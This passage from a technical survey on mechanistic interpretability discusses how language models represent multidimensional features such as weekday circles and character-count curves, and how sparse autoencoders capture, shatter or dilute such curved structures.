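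With $\epsilon = 0.1$, consider a band centred on $x = 0$. The typical distance from its centre line is $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, so its half-width is 0.071, and it contains the points within about 4 degrees of the top or bottom of the circle, which make up 4.5% of the total. A band near the rim contains many more points because the circle runs almost parallel to it there. The best band has its centre line at $x = 0.887$ and a half-width of $0.1\sqrt{0.5+0.887^2} \approx 0.113$, so it reaches from $x = 0.773$ to the rim. It contains every point within 39.4 degrees of the rightmost one, or 22% of the circle.

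A round Gaussian cloud looks even less like a mixture, with 8% of its points in its best band, but its separability index is zero, so it is reducible. Seven equally common dog breeds, each with its own perpendicular direction, have the opposite problem. They look like a mixture because a band that contains every breed but one holds six-sevenths of the points, or 86%.

The scores did reasonably well on GPT-2. Engels and colleagues averaged them over several two-dimensional projections of each cluster of latents and ranked the 1,000 clusters by $S(1-M_\epsilon)$. The clusters for weekdays, years and months, which the researchers had picked out by eye, came 9th, 15th and 28th. Two-dimensional projections could still misjudge a feature that needs three or more dimensions.

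Counting the dimensions a property occupies is easier than deciding how to group them. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies the property of a word's sound that decides between "a" and "an". After one direction was removed from the token embeddings of three models, neither a new linear classifier nor a new nonlinear one could detect the property better than chance, so it occupies a single dimension. If a property were represented as a circle, removing one direction would leave information in a second, but would not show whether the two directions were one feature or two.

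### A stricter superposition hypothesis?

With irreducible features in place of directions, the superposition hypothesis becomes

$$\mathbf{x}(t) = \sum_i \mathbf{V}_i\,\mathbf{f}_i(t)$$

where $t$ is the input, each $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a low-dimensional irreducible feature, and the matrix $\mathbf{V}_i$ places it in its own subspace of the activation space. As before, there are many more features than dimensions, and few features are active at once. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, so a unit vector from one has only a small dot product with any unit vector from another. If every matrix has a single column, this is the original hypothesis.

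Engels and colleagues call their hypothesis stricter than the original, even though it admits more kinds of feature. They reason that choosing perpendicular axes inside each subspace turns a multidimensional feature into a sum of one-dimensional ones, so every network that fits the new hypothesis also fits the old one. The reverse should not hold, because the old hypothesis allows the weekday circle to count as a cosine feature and a sine feature, however tightly the two depend on each other. The new one is meant to rule this out by requiring separate features to be independent.

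But the hypothesis as written still allows the cosine and the sine to be listed as separate features. Each is one-dimensional, so it cannot be split and is automatically irreducible, and the list meets every stated condition. Only independence between features would rule the list out, and that condition appears in the surrounding explanation, not in the hypothesis itself. Taken literally, independence is a demanding requirement, since a feature for French text and a feature for the word "le" are surely not independent.

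Features with more dimensions also take up more of the activation space. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces can still grow exponentially with the dimension of that space. But the exponent in their lower bound shrinks with the square of each feature's dimension, so it is a quarter as large for planes as for single directions. Their upper bound is much higher. If the true number is close to the lower bound, there is strong pressure on networks to use as few dimensions as possible for each feature.

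### The same network with different inputs

The definition concerns a distribution, so different text can change whether a feature counts as separable even if the network stays the same. By the strict definition, latitude and longitude, the standard example of a separable pair, aren't separable for real towns, because towns are not spread independently over the two. On the US mainland, for example, a town at Miami's latitude has to be in Florida or near the southern tip of Texas.

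Intensity can hide the fact that two dimensions form one feature. Suppose a model represents the weekday as an angle, and how strongly the text is about that day as the distance from the centre. If the angles are evenly spread and the distances follow a Rayleigh distribution, the points form a round Gaussian cloud. The separability index then falls to zero, so the feature counts as two independent numbers. But neither number means anything by itself, and each angle still represents the same time of the week.

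Features with only a few values are also hard to classify. Seven isolated points in a plane always form a mixture by the formula, since a line through any two of them holds two-sevenths of the probability. Seven spokes are also a mixture, because each lies on a line through the centre. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekday "circle" is really seven spokes, it is reducible in the strict sense, and only the graded scores, which need a cutoff, could justify calling it one feature. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, seven evenly spaced points score 29% on the mixture index, compared with 22% for the full circle. Engels and colleagues judged one artificial cloud unlikely to be a mixture at 17.84% and another likely to be one at 25.90%, so a perfect circle's score falls between the two. The ranking of clusters also depends on how the scores are combined. Under another rule that Engels and colleagues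 tried, the weekdays and years barely moved, but the months dropped from 28th to 105th.

It isn't clear whether mutually exclusive values should count as separate features or as one. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that they are one. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, it can't be Bob, so a network can keep a "subject" variable in one subspace and let the names share it. In a small network with two groups of 20 features, where at most one feature per group was active at a time, the groups ended up in perpendicular subspaces while the features inside each group overlapped. Huang and Hahn describe each such group as one irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues, but the mixture condition would split it into several, as it does with the dog breeds. Both ways of counting are coherent,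 and they differ over whether a feature is a variable or one of its values.

Independence may also be the wrong requirement for keeping variables apart. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes. To predict the next token, a network has to track the likely state of each process. Tracking them jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes only two per process. The networks tracked them separately, with 95% of the variance in their activations fitting into 11 dimensions and the subspaces for different processes nearly perpendicular. Networks with 480 dimensions, enough to track the processes jointly, did much the same.

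The networks also kept the records separate when each process depended on the ones before it in a chain, so that the states varied together. This separation depended on conditional independence, meaning that, given the token it has just seen, a network can update its record of each process without using the others. A separability test on the states would find them dependent and group them together. The result comes from artificial data, but it shows that a network can represent variables separately even when they are statistically dependent.

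*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) starts from concepts instead of statistics. It takes a list of concepts as given, assigns each its own map into activation space, and treats the activation as the sum of the maps' outputs plus whatever else is present. This lets researchers search for the shape of one chosen concept, but they have to decide beforehand whether "location" is a single concept or "latitude" and "longitude" are two.

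### Midnight on Tuesday

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah suggested a different test. He thought one could probably describe any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional ones, so the question is which description is more natural. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a continuous feature. He also asked whether some set of one-dimensional features is an especially natural way to parameterise the multidimensional one. A circle with seven preferred directions would then look more like a collection of features than a circle whose directions were all alike.

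Engels and colleagues do not include continuity in their definition, though they note that filling the gaps between days would lower the mixture index. The evidence for continuity in the weekday circle is weak, since early and late times moved the activation only a little and Gupta and colleagues found seven separate stable regions.

Even a clear finding that a representation is continuous would settle only part of the question. Continuity can distinguish a curve from a handful of isolated points, but a map of towns is continuous in every direction and may still consist of two features, latitude and longitude. A two-dimensional feature also doesn't have to be continuous. For example, a model that stores the last digit of a number as an angle may never need a point between 3 and 4, but it could still use both dimensions together.

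### What the network does with the parts

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their main definition is statistical and involves no interventions, and in an appendix they consider one that does. For a given set of prompts, a *representation space* is a subspace whose contents, when copied from one prompt to another, always transfer the answer too. It is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces, and if running the rest of the network on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running it on both together.

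They set this definition aside because it needs a chosen set of prompts and so can't guide an open-ended search. As written, it also requires each part to be a representation space itself, so either part alone must control the whole answer. Latitude and longitude would fail this requirement for a question about where a town is, because copying only the latitude from one town to another would produce a third place. The definition is therefore better at detecting duplicate copies of the same information than at detecting two variables that each supply half of it.

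*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features by what a network stores them for. A *presence-coding* feature records whether something is there, such as the word "January". A *value-coding* feature records a number that the network can read off linearly, such as a coordinate. Both kinds can produce a circle or map. When the researchers trained a small network to compress lists of the words that occur in Wikipedia passages, its directions for the twelve months formed a circle, for the same statistical reason as in word embeddings. This circle was twelve features sharing a limited number of dimensions. A linear decoder could still recover each month individually, and in networks with more dimensions the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

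Their other example is a map of US cities. They trained a network to tell whether one city lies north or south, and east or west, of another, using each pair only once so that no cities appeared together more often than others. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. When they removed everything except the two coordinates from the network's representation of the cities, its accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed just the coordinates, it fell to 22%, about what guessing among the four directions would give.

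The network can determine north or south from the latitudes alone and east or west from the longitudes alone, so the task has two separate parts even though latitude and longitude are not independent across real cities. This seems a better reason to count two features than anything about how US cities are distributed. It isn't proof, because Prieto and colleagues removed both coordinates together and did not test whether damaging one leaves the other half of the answer intact.

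One proposal is to tell the two kinds of structure apart by checking whether a shape matches how often things occur together. This works when the researcher controls the data. It is less decisive for a language model's circle of months, because the order of the months in text is also the order a model would need to calculate with them.

Wurgaft and colleagues come closer to testing whether two dimensions are separately controllable. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and showed a language model long random walks between neighbouring points. The model's average activations for the 25 points lay on a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row of the model's predictions but barely changed the column, and moving along the other did the reverse. By this standard the sheet carries two variables. But the sheet bulges like part of a sphere, so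 no rotation cleanly separates rows and columns onto different axes. The statistical definition splits features only along straight directions, so these two variables would be hard to find with it.

Huang and Hahn divided the whole activation space into subspaces and tested the division with interventions. Their method rotates the space so that, within each subspace, activations lie close to their nearest neighbours, and it merges subspaces that share too much information. They then swapped the contents of one subspace at a time between prompts in GPT-2 and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the effect was spread across subspaces. The coefficient is 0 when every subspace matters equally and near 1 when only one matters. Over five tests on pieces of information such as the previous word, the average was 0.71 for their subspaces, 0.56 for clusters of SAE latents and 0.21 for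 random subspaces. So a division found without labels can match variables that the model uses. However, the search began with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, which is far too large to isolate a plane.

Rotation is the clearest case in which two dimensions belong together, and Engels and colleagues link their interventional definition to this idea from group theory. If a model added one day by rotating the weekday plane 51.4 degrees, every line through the centre would move, so the model couldn't update the coordinate along any direction without also using the other coordinate. Moving north on a map changes latitude without changing longitude. This difference doesn't depend on how often each weekday or town occurs in the text.

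In Llama 3.1, the weekday circle does not qualify as a single feature, because the model does its adding on the number circles instead. The period-10 circle is a good candidate, but the period-2 circle needs only one dimension, because whole numbers fall on just two opposite points of it.

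## Is a represented quantity one continuous variable or many discrete features?

The number of characters in a line of text is a better test of continuous features than the day of the week, because it takes many more values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, keeps this count and uses it to determine where to break a line. The paper describes the same mechanism in two ways, first using discrete latents and then using a continuous curve.

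Emails, source code and many other documents wrap at a fixed width. To continue such a document, a model has to work out the width from earlier lines, count the characters on the current line and check whether the next word fits. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a prompt wrapped at 50 characters ends with the line "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make it 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because the line would be only 46 characters long. The model can't see how much room is left, as a person looking at the page can, because it receives a list of token numbers with no lengths attached.

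The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku assigns high probability to line breaks in the right places.

### A straight-line probe and a curve

After layer 1, a linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This shows that the activation along some direction rises steadily with the count, but not that the model stores the count along that direction alone, because the probe doesn't measure how activations vary in other directions. If the counts lay evenly along a half-circle running from bottom to top, the height of each point would predict its count with an $R^2$ of 0.986, even though the curve turns through 180 degrees.

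Probes can also do well on curves that bend much more. Karkada and colleagues show that if a representation consists of waves of different lengths, a probe can weight the waves so that they add up to roughly a straight line, and each extra wave reduces the error.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations of all tokens with the same count, which gave them 150 vectors. It took six principal components to capture 95% of the variance in these vectors, whereas one would have been enough if the count had a single direction. The points form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. Individual tokens scatter around the averages, and classifiers trained to pick the exact count had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters.

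The researchers first suspected a curve because of the latents in a crosscoder, a kind of sparse dictionary that covers several layers. Of its 10 million latents, ten rise and fall smoothly with the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so their ranges overlap and two are active for most counts. Together they cover the curve much as place cells in an animal's brain cover a track, and the latents for higher counts cover wider ranges. The researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten latents alone and got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

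Latents can each cover a different range of the count only because the curve bends. Along a straight line, the dot product with any fixed direction is highest at one end, so a latent that switched on partway would stay on until the end. If the code for a value $z$ between 0 and 1 includes both $z$ and $z^2$, a later layer can compute $z - z^2$ with one dot product, which peaks in the middle. Modell and colleagues suggest that networks bend their representations into extra dimensions because this lets the next layer read more functions of the value linearly.

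Gurnee and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the model uses this part of the activation. Removing the leading components of the 150 averages from one early layer strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In the aluminum prompt, they also subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers. Doing this only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

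### How the model detects the end of a line

An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and copies information mainly from the tokens where the dot product is largest. In Haiku, each newline token carries the width of the line it ends, and the current token carries the count so far. Both quantities lie on curves. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full.

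On a single circle, this takes one line of trigonometry. Give the count $i$ the angle $\omega i$ and the width $k$ the angle $\omega k$, and let the head rotate the counts by $\omega\varepsilon$. The dot product is then

$$\cos\omega(i+\varepsilon)\cos\omega k + \sin\omega(i+\varepsilon)\sin\omega k = \cos\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)$$

which depends only on the space left, $k-i$, and peaks when that equals $\varepsilon$. The same head therefore works for lines of any width. If each quantity had only one dimension, the head could do little more than multiply the two numbers. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, and so would a count of 30 and a width of 70, although one line has 8 characters left and the other 40.

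Gurnee and colleagues found that a sum of several waves fits Haiku's curve well, explaining at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. A linear map can slide such a curve along itself by rotating each wave through its own angle. Most curves that bend as sharply can't be slid this way.

Haiku builds these curves from parts that are each nearly one-dimensional. A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely, because its output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17, so the model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve on which the different amounts of remaining space are evenly spread. The character count is built similarly, by five heads in the first layer that each write roughly along a ray and whose outputs add up to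 a curve.

The researchers also used the mechanism to mislead the model. The string "@@" marks positions in files that list changes to code, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, these heads attended to it as well as to the previous newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

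To decide whether to break the line, the model must compare the space left with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the network, the average activations for these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately. If we plot the space left on one axis and the word's length on the other, then with 8 characters left, "tin" is at (8, 4) and "aluminum" at (8, 9), counting the space before each word. The diagonal separates the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues applied the corresponding plane, taken from the averages, to real text, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. This means that, given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time.

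At this last step, the usual description of one direction per quantity is nearly right. The numbers run only from 1 to 15, so the model can represent them distinctly without much curvature.

### Why the curve ripples

Telling a count of 42 from one of 50 would be easier if each count's representation were similar to those of nearby counts and perpendicular to all the others. That is easy to arrange with 150 dimensions, but Haiku uses about six. With so few, the curve has to turn back towards directions it has already used. The similarity between two counts therefore falls below zero and then rises again as the counts get further apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", a term from signal processing for the oscillation that follows a sharp peak.

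A circle squeezed into five dimensions shows the effect. Give the point at angle $\varphi$ the vector

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\left(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\varphi,\ \sqrt2\sin\varphi,\ \sqrt2\cos2\varphi,\ \sqrt2\sin2\varphi\right)$$

The similarity of two points an angle $\varphi$ apart is then

$$s(\varphi) = \frac{1+2\cos\varphi+2\cos2\varphi}{5}$$

This is 1 for identical points, 0 at 72 degrees, −0.2 at 120 degrees and 0.2 at 180 degrees, so points on opposite sides of the circle are more alike than points 120 degrees apart. The ripple comes from the second pair of coordinates, which goes round twice for each time the first does. Adding faster waves would narrow the peak and flatten the rest, but each wave requires two more dimensions.

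Gurnee and colleagues got the same pattern from a simulation. They confined 100 points to the surface of a sphere in six dimensions and let each one attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest. The points settled into a rippled loop with two rings of raised similarity. In three dimensions, the loop looks like the seam of a baseball.

Ringing also appears without PCA, in the cosine similarities between the average activations, between the classifiers' weights and between the latents' directions. This matters because PCA itself could cause ripples in a plot. Dyer and Kording warn that it extracts waves from almost any data that vary smoothly.

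The other possible source is the training text. Karkada and colleagues explain ripples as the faster waves in the pattern of how often words occur together, and *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, such as that of a sphere for objects in the night sky. This explanation shares most of its mathematics with the one from limited space, since in both the strongest waves of a similarity pattern survive. However, Karkada and colleagues' proofs concern word embeddings, and the model has to compute a character count from the lengths of tokens, so limited space seems the better explanation here.

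Either way, components with little variance can matter a great deal. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, a wave with frequency $k_n$ has the size

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how far apart two words can be and still often occur together. For fast waves, this is roughly proportional to $1/k_n$. But two neighbours a small distance $\Delta$ apart differ along the wave by up to about $a_nk_n\Delta$, which hardly depends on $k_n$. A wave five times as fast as another has only about a twenty-fifth of its variance, yet it separates close neighbours just as well. Someone who kept only the largest components and called the rest noise would keep the overall shape and lose much of the fine resolution.

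Modell and colleagues ran into this problem in text embeddings. They doubted the usual explanation that the small components are mostly noise, because these components often had clear structure. But distances in the embeddings matched a simple concept such as the calendar only after the researchers left the small components out.

### Distance along the curve

A rippled curve turns back on itself, so the straight-line distance between two points can misrepresent how closely related they are. Modell and colleagues propose measuring along the curve instead. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as days of the year and the number of days between them. They assume that each value has its own direction, that this direction changes continuously with the value, and that the directions of nearby values have cosine similarity $g(d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance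 between the values and $g$ starts at 1 and decreases.

For two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ of length one, the squared distance is $2 - 2\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$. For nearby values, the similarity is about $1 + g'(0)d^2$, so

$$\lVert\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\rVert \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d$$

Every small step along the curve is therefore the same multiple of the matching step in the concept. Adding up the steps gives the paper's theorem that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, however the curve bends.

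Modell and colleagues tested this by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the steps. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, length along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. Colours fitted a colour wheel less well. Years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. The correlation reached 0.99 when they replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They tried the logarithm only after the ordinary scale had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

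The theorem gives the continuous description a measure of how far apart any two values are, which a list of latents lacks. But the theorem assumes continuity, so it can't establish it. The definition also covers features with a single value and features whose values form a tree.

### The same count in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the character count in models with public weights, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters.

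| Model | Layer with the best linear probe | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in top three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

In all of these models except GPT-2, the averages for the different counts lie in a compact subspace, and in the clearest cases they form a smooth helix. Sparse dictionaries for Llama 3.1 and Gemma-2 also contain latents that each peak at a particular point along the line. Compared with Haiku, the probes are less accurate, the signal is clearest in later layers, and three components are usually enough instead of six.

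Some of these differences may come from the text. Gurnee and colleagues used text with many line widths, but if every line is 150 characters wide, the character count and the space left add up to about 150, so probing can't show which one the model is tracking. The fitted helices of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma-2 turn about once every 155 characters, which is close to the line length. PCA tends to fit waves to the range of the data, so the period may not come from the models.

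Size doesn't explain which models can count. GPT-2-XL predicted only 19.7% of the line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky attribute this gap to differences in training data. A low probe score also doesn't mean that a model can't do the task. The Gemma-3 models had low probe scores but predicted between 63.9% and 75.1% of the breaks.

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, for sentences of a set number of words and found a similar mechanism. Three attention heads in one layer respond at different but overlapping distances from the end of the sentence. The heads' keys carry the target length, and their queries carry the current position. The keys and queries each lie on a curve, the two curves line up roughly where position equals target, and the similarities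 between keys and queries show ringing. The same heads also respond near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared how the model stores lengths in different tasks. They matched each length in one task to the length in another with the most similar key vector. The matched lengths fell close to a straight line ($r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97), so a single conversion factor relates a length in words to a length in characters. One would expect this if the model had one scale for length, but separate sets of features for each task would not have to line up.

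### Two descriptions of one mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues call the two accounts of Haiku's count dual. In the first, the activities of ten latents give the count, and an attention head uses a table of weights between latents to compare it with the line's width. In the second, the count is a position on a curve, and the head rotates that curve. If ten latents tiled the count curve and ten tiled the width curve, the table would have 100 entries, while the second account needs only a rotation and an offset. They call this extra burden a "complexity tax". They think the account in terms of latents may well be true, but that stopping there makes the computation seem more complicated than it needs to be.

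The geometry is harder to find without starting from latents. Gurnee and colleagues first tried this and made little progress, because they hadn't separated the count from the line's width and didn't expect the width to be stored only on newlines. They learned from the latents which quantities to look for. The geometric method also requires a variable that researchers can already name and measure. The team had only latents for steps such as predicting the word "aluminum".

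An instrumentalist can use whichever account is more convenient. A realist can point out that the accounts are not quite equivalent. Ten independent features could take any combination of strengths, but here the count largely determines all ten. Turning on the latents for 20 and 100 characters together would give a vector off the curve that doesn't represent any single count. A list of latents omits this constraint unless it includes the rule relating their strengths, and that rule describes the curve. After finding one boundary head, the researchers also correctly inferred from the curve that there had to be others, because a single head couldn't produce a curved output.

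Dictionaries of different sizes divide the count in much the same places, even though a larger one might be expected to cut the curve more finely. This is the best evidence that the latents are more than arbitrary slices. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the latents' ranges are laid out from a fixed point, the start of the line. However, some latents do split: three cover roughly the same stretch, from 20 to 45 characters, but one of these responds more to wide lines and another to lines that are almost full. Dictionaries trained by the same method might also agree because of the method. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) finds that SAEs often break curves up in a less orderly way.

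The realist's case is therefore stronger for the curve than for the ten latents, but the curve may still leave out part of what the network uses. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Removing the three main components of the count sharply increased the model's line-breaking errors. The original model missed the right width by 13.5 characters on average. When they trained it to move its activations closer to an ideal helix, without scoring its output, the error fell to 7.3. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error was still 12.9.

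Ordinary training on the task did better, with an error of 4.6, and hardly changed the helix. The ideal shape accounted for 69% of the variance in the helix coordinates before ordinary training and 73% after it, compared with 93% after training on the shape. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from changes outside those three dimensions. Todd and colleagues could recover much of the gain from training on the shape by copying either a different low-dimensional subspace or activations from later layers.

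## What does a sparse dictionary do to a curved structure?

Ten latents divided Haiku's character-count curve into neat, overlapping stretches, but sparse dictionaries split most curves less neatly. In Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs spread years, weekdays and temperatures over many partly redundant latents, and different SAEs spread them differently. Perhaps the curve is the real unit and the latents are arbitrary pieces of it. Or perhaps the network does use a fixed set of single directions, and current dictionaries are too small or too sparse to find them. Results from October 2026 make the second explanation harder to dismiss, although they come from text-embedding models, not from inside a language model.

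### Activations as sums of curves

Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, start from the same kind of sum as Modell and colleagues, in which each concept in the input contributes a point on its own manifold. The manifold can be a curve, a surface or, as in the usual linear representation hypothesis, a ray from the origin. They use this model to work out what it would mean for an SAE to find a curve, but don't claim that real networks fit it exactly.

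A circle of radius 1 shows the three outcomes they distinguish:

- *Capture:* a few latents serve the whole circle. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down are enough. The point at 30 degrees, for example, is 0.87 of "right" plus 0.5 of "up".
- *Shattering:* each latent covers its own short stretch, and only one is active at a time. With 36 latents, one every 10 degrees, the error never exceeds 0.09.
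- *Dilution:* several latents are active at each point and their ranges overlap heavily, but no small group accounts for the whole circle.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Capture reconstructs the circle perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours tiling. With the four latents above, the strengths at each point add up to 1.27 on average, while with 36 latents they add up to about 1. An SAE that is penalised for the sum of strengths can therefore lower its loss by tiling the circle.

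Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture happens under certain conditions. Suppose a curve lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace, some $k$ latents span exactly that subspace, and every pair of latents in the dictionary has an absolute cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. If the dictionary reconstructs the curve with a small error, then those $k$ latents alone reconstruct it to within a fixed multiple of that error. For a circle, the limit is 1/3, so every pair of latents must be within about 20 degrees of a right angle. For a curve that lies in six dimensions, like the one for character count, the limit is 1/11, or about 5 degrees.

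These conditions are demanding, and a dictionary that cuts a circle into ten pieces fails them because neighbouring latents are only 36 degrees apart. The theorem also assumes that the right latents exist, and its proof uses an idealised procedure that picks latents one at a time and allows negative strengths. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it needs at least three latents to cover a circle around the origin, even though the circle spans only two dimensions.

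Bhalla and colleagues show that a dictionary of points, instead of directions, fails when activations are sums. Such a dictionary rebuilds each activation by averaging nearby points, and each point then stands for a particular combination, such as a Tuesday in 1950. Covering every combination of seven days and a hundred years would take 700 points, whereas separate directions for the days and the years would take 107.

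### Dilution in Llama

The researchers first tried SAEs on artificial data. They made 48 manifolds, six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They placed each manifold at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space and added up points from four at a time. Their SAEs had 512 latents and kept only the strongest few for each input, with a limit between 3 and 25.

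When the limit on active latents was low, the same latents were used for unrelated shapes, and when it was high, many redundant latents were active at each point. Compact groups appeared in between, but the evidence for the best limit is mixed. The groups were clearest at limits of roughly 8 to 16, consistent with the ten or so dimensions that four shapes take up on average, but the capture score peaked near 4. The benchmark is also fairly easy, because all 48 shapes together need only about as many dimensions as the space has, whereas a language model is thought to store far more features than it has dimensions.

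The researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then rebuilt each curve from a growing number of latents, always adding the one whose direction explained most of what was left. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions that the curve occupied, so the SAEs had diluted the curves by spreading them over extra latents.

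The individual latents still made sense. Along the curve of years, some responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, while others responded to the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one latent for cold weather at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the two latents belong to the same scale.

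Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs and found that individual latents matched poorly, both in direction and in their activity on random text. On inputs from a single curve, however, the SAEs' patterns of activity had very similar shapes. They conclude that different SAEs capture the same curves but divide them up differently. Bhalla and colleagues point out that any SAE that reconstructs activations well has to preserve their shape, so this is weaker evidence for curves than it sounds.

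### Finding the pieces of a curve

If a curve is spread over many latents, a researcher has to find out which latents belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that point in similar directions. This method can fail for a captured curve, because its latents may be at right angles to one another, and for a tiled curve, because latents for distant stretches can point in very different directions.

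Bhalla and colleagues look at which latents are active together instead. Two latents may coincide only because both tend to accompany a third, so the researchers fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

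The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents, and is zero if they are independent given the states of all the others. Negative couplings are as informative as positive ones, since latents that divide a curve into pieces exclude each other. A community-detection algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign.

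In theory, the signs of the couplings also show what the SAE has done to the curve. They are mostly positive for capture, mostly negative for shattering and mixed for dilution. I doubt this works for a circle, the simplest curve. If an SAE captures a circle with the four latents above, "left" and "right" are never active together, so their coupling is negative.

Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping latents, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, while similarity of direction did not. But a much simpler measure, how often one latent is active given that another is, worked about as well as the Ising couplings. On a full SAE, the Ising method recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. However, dilution, the usual outcome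 in Llama, produces mixed couplings, which make groups hard to detect. The researchers call the method a workaround until someone builds dictionaries designed to find curves directly.

### Could one curve use up a dictionary?

A larger dictionary should find more features, unless the extra latents all go to curves that it has already found. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a budgeting problem. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, and $L_i(n)$ the SAE's loss on that feature when it has $n$ latents for it. An ideal SAE with $N$ latents divides them up so as to minimise

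$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If a feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, one latent is enough to represent it, so a dictionary with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common features. If a feature lies on a curve, the second, tenth and thousandth latents may each still improve the reconstruction a little. When the curve is common enough, that small improvement can reduce the average error more than using the latent for a rare feature would.

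To see when this happens, suppose that frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, tiling soon stops being worthwhile and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

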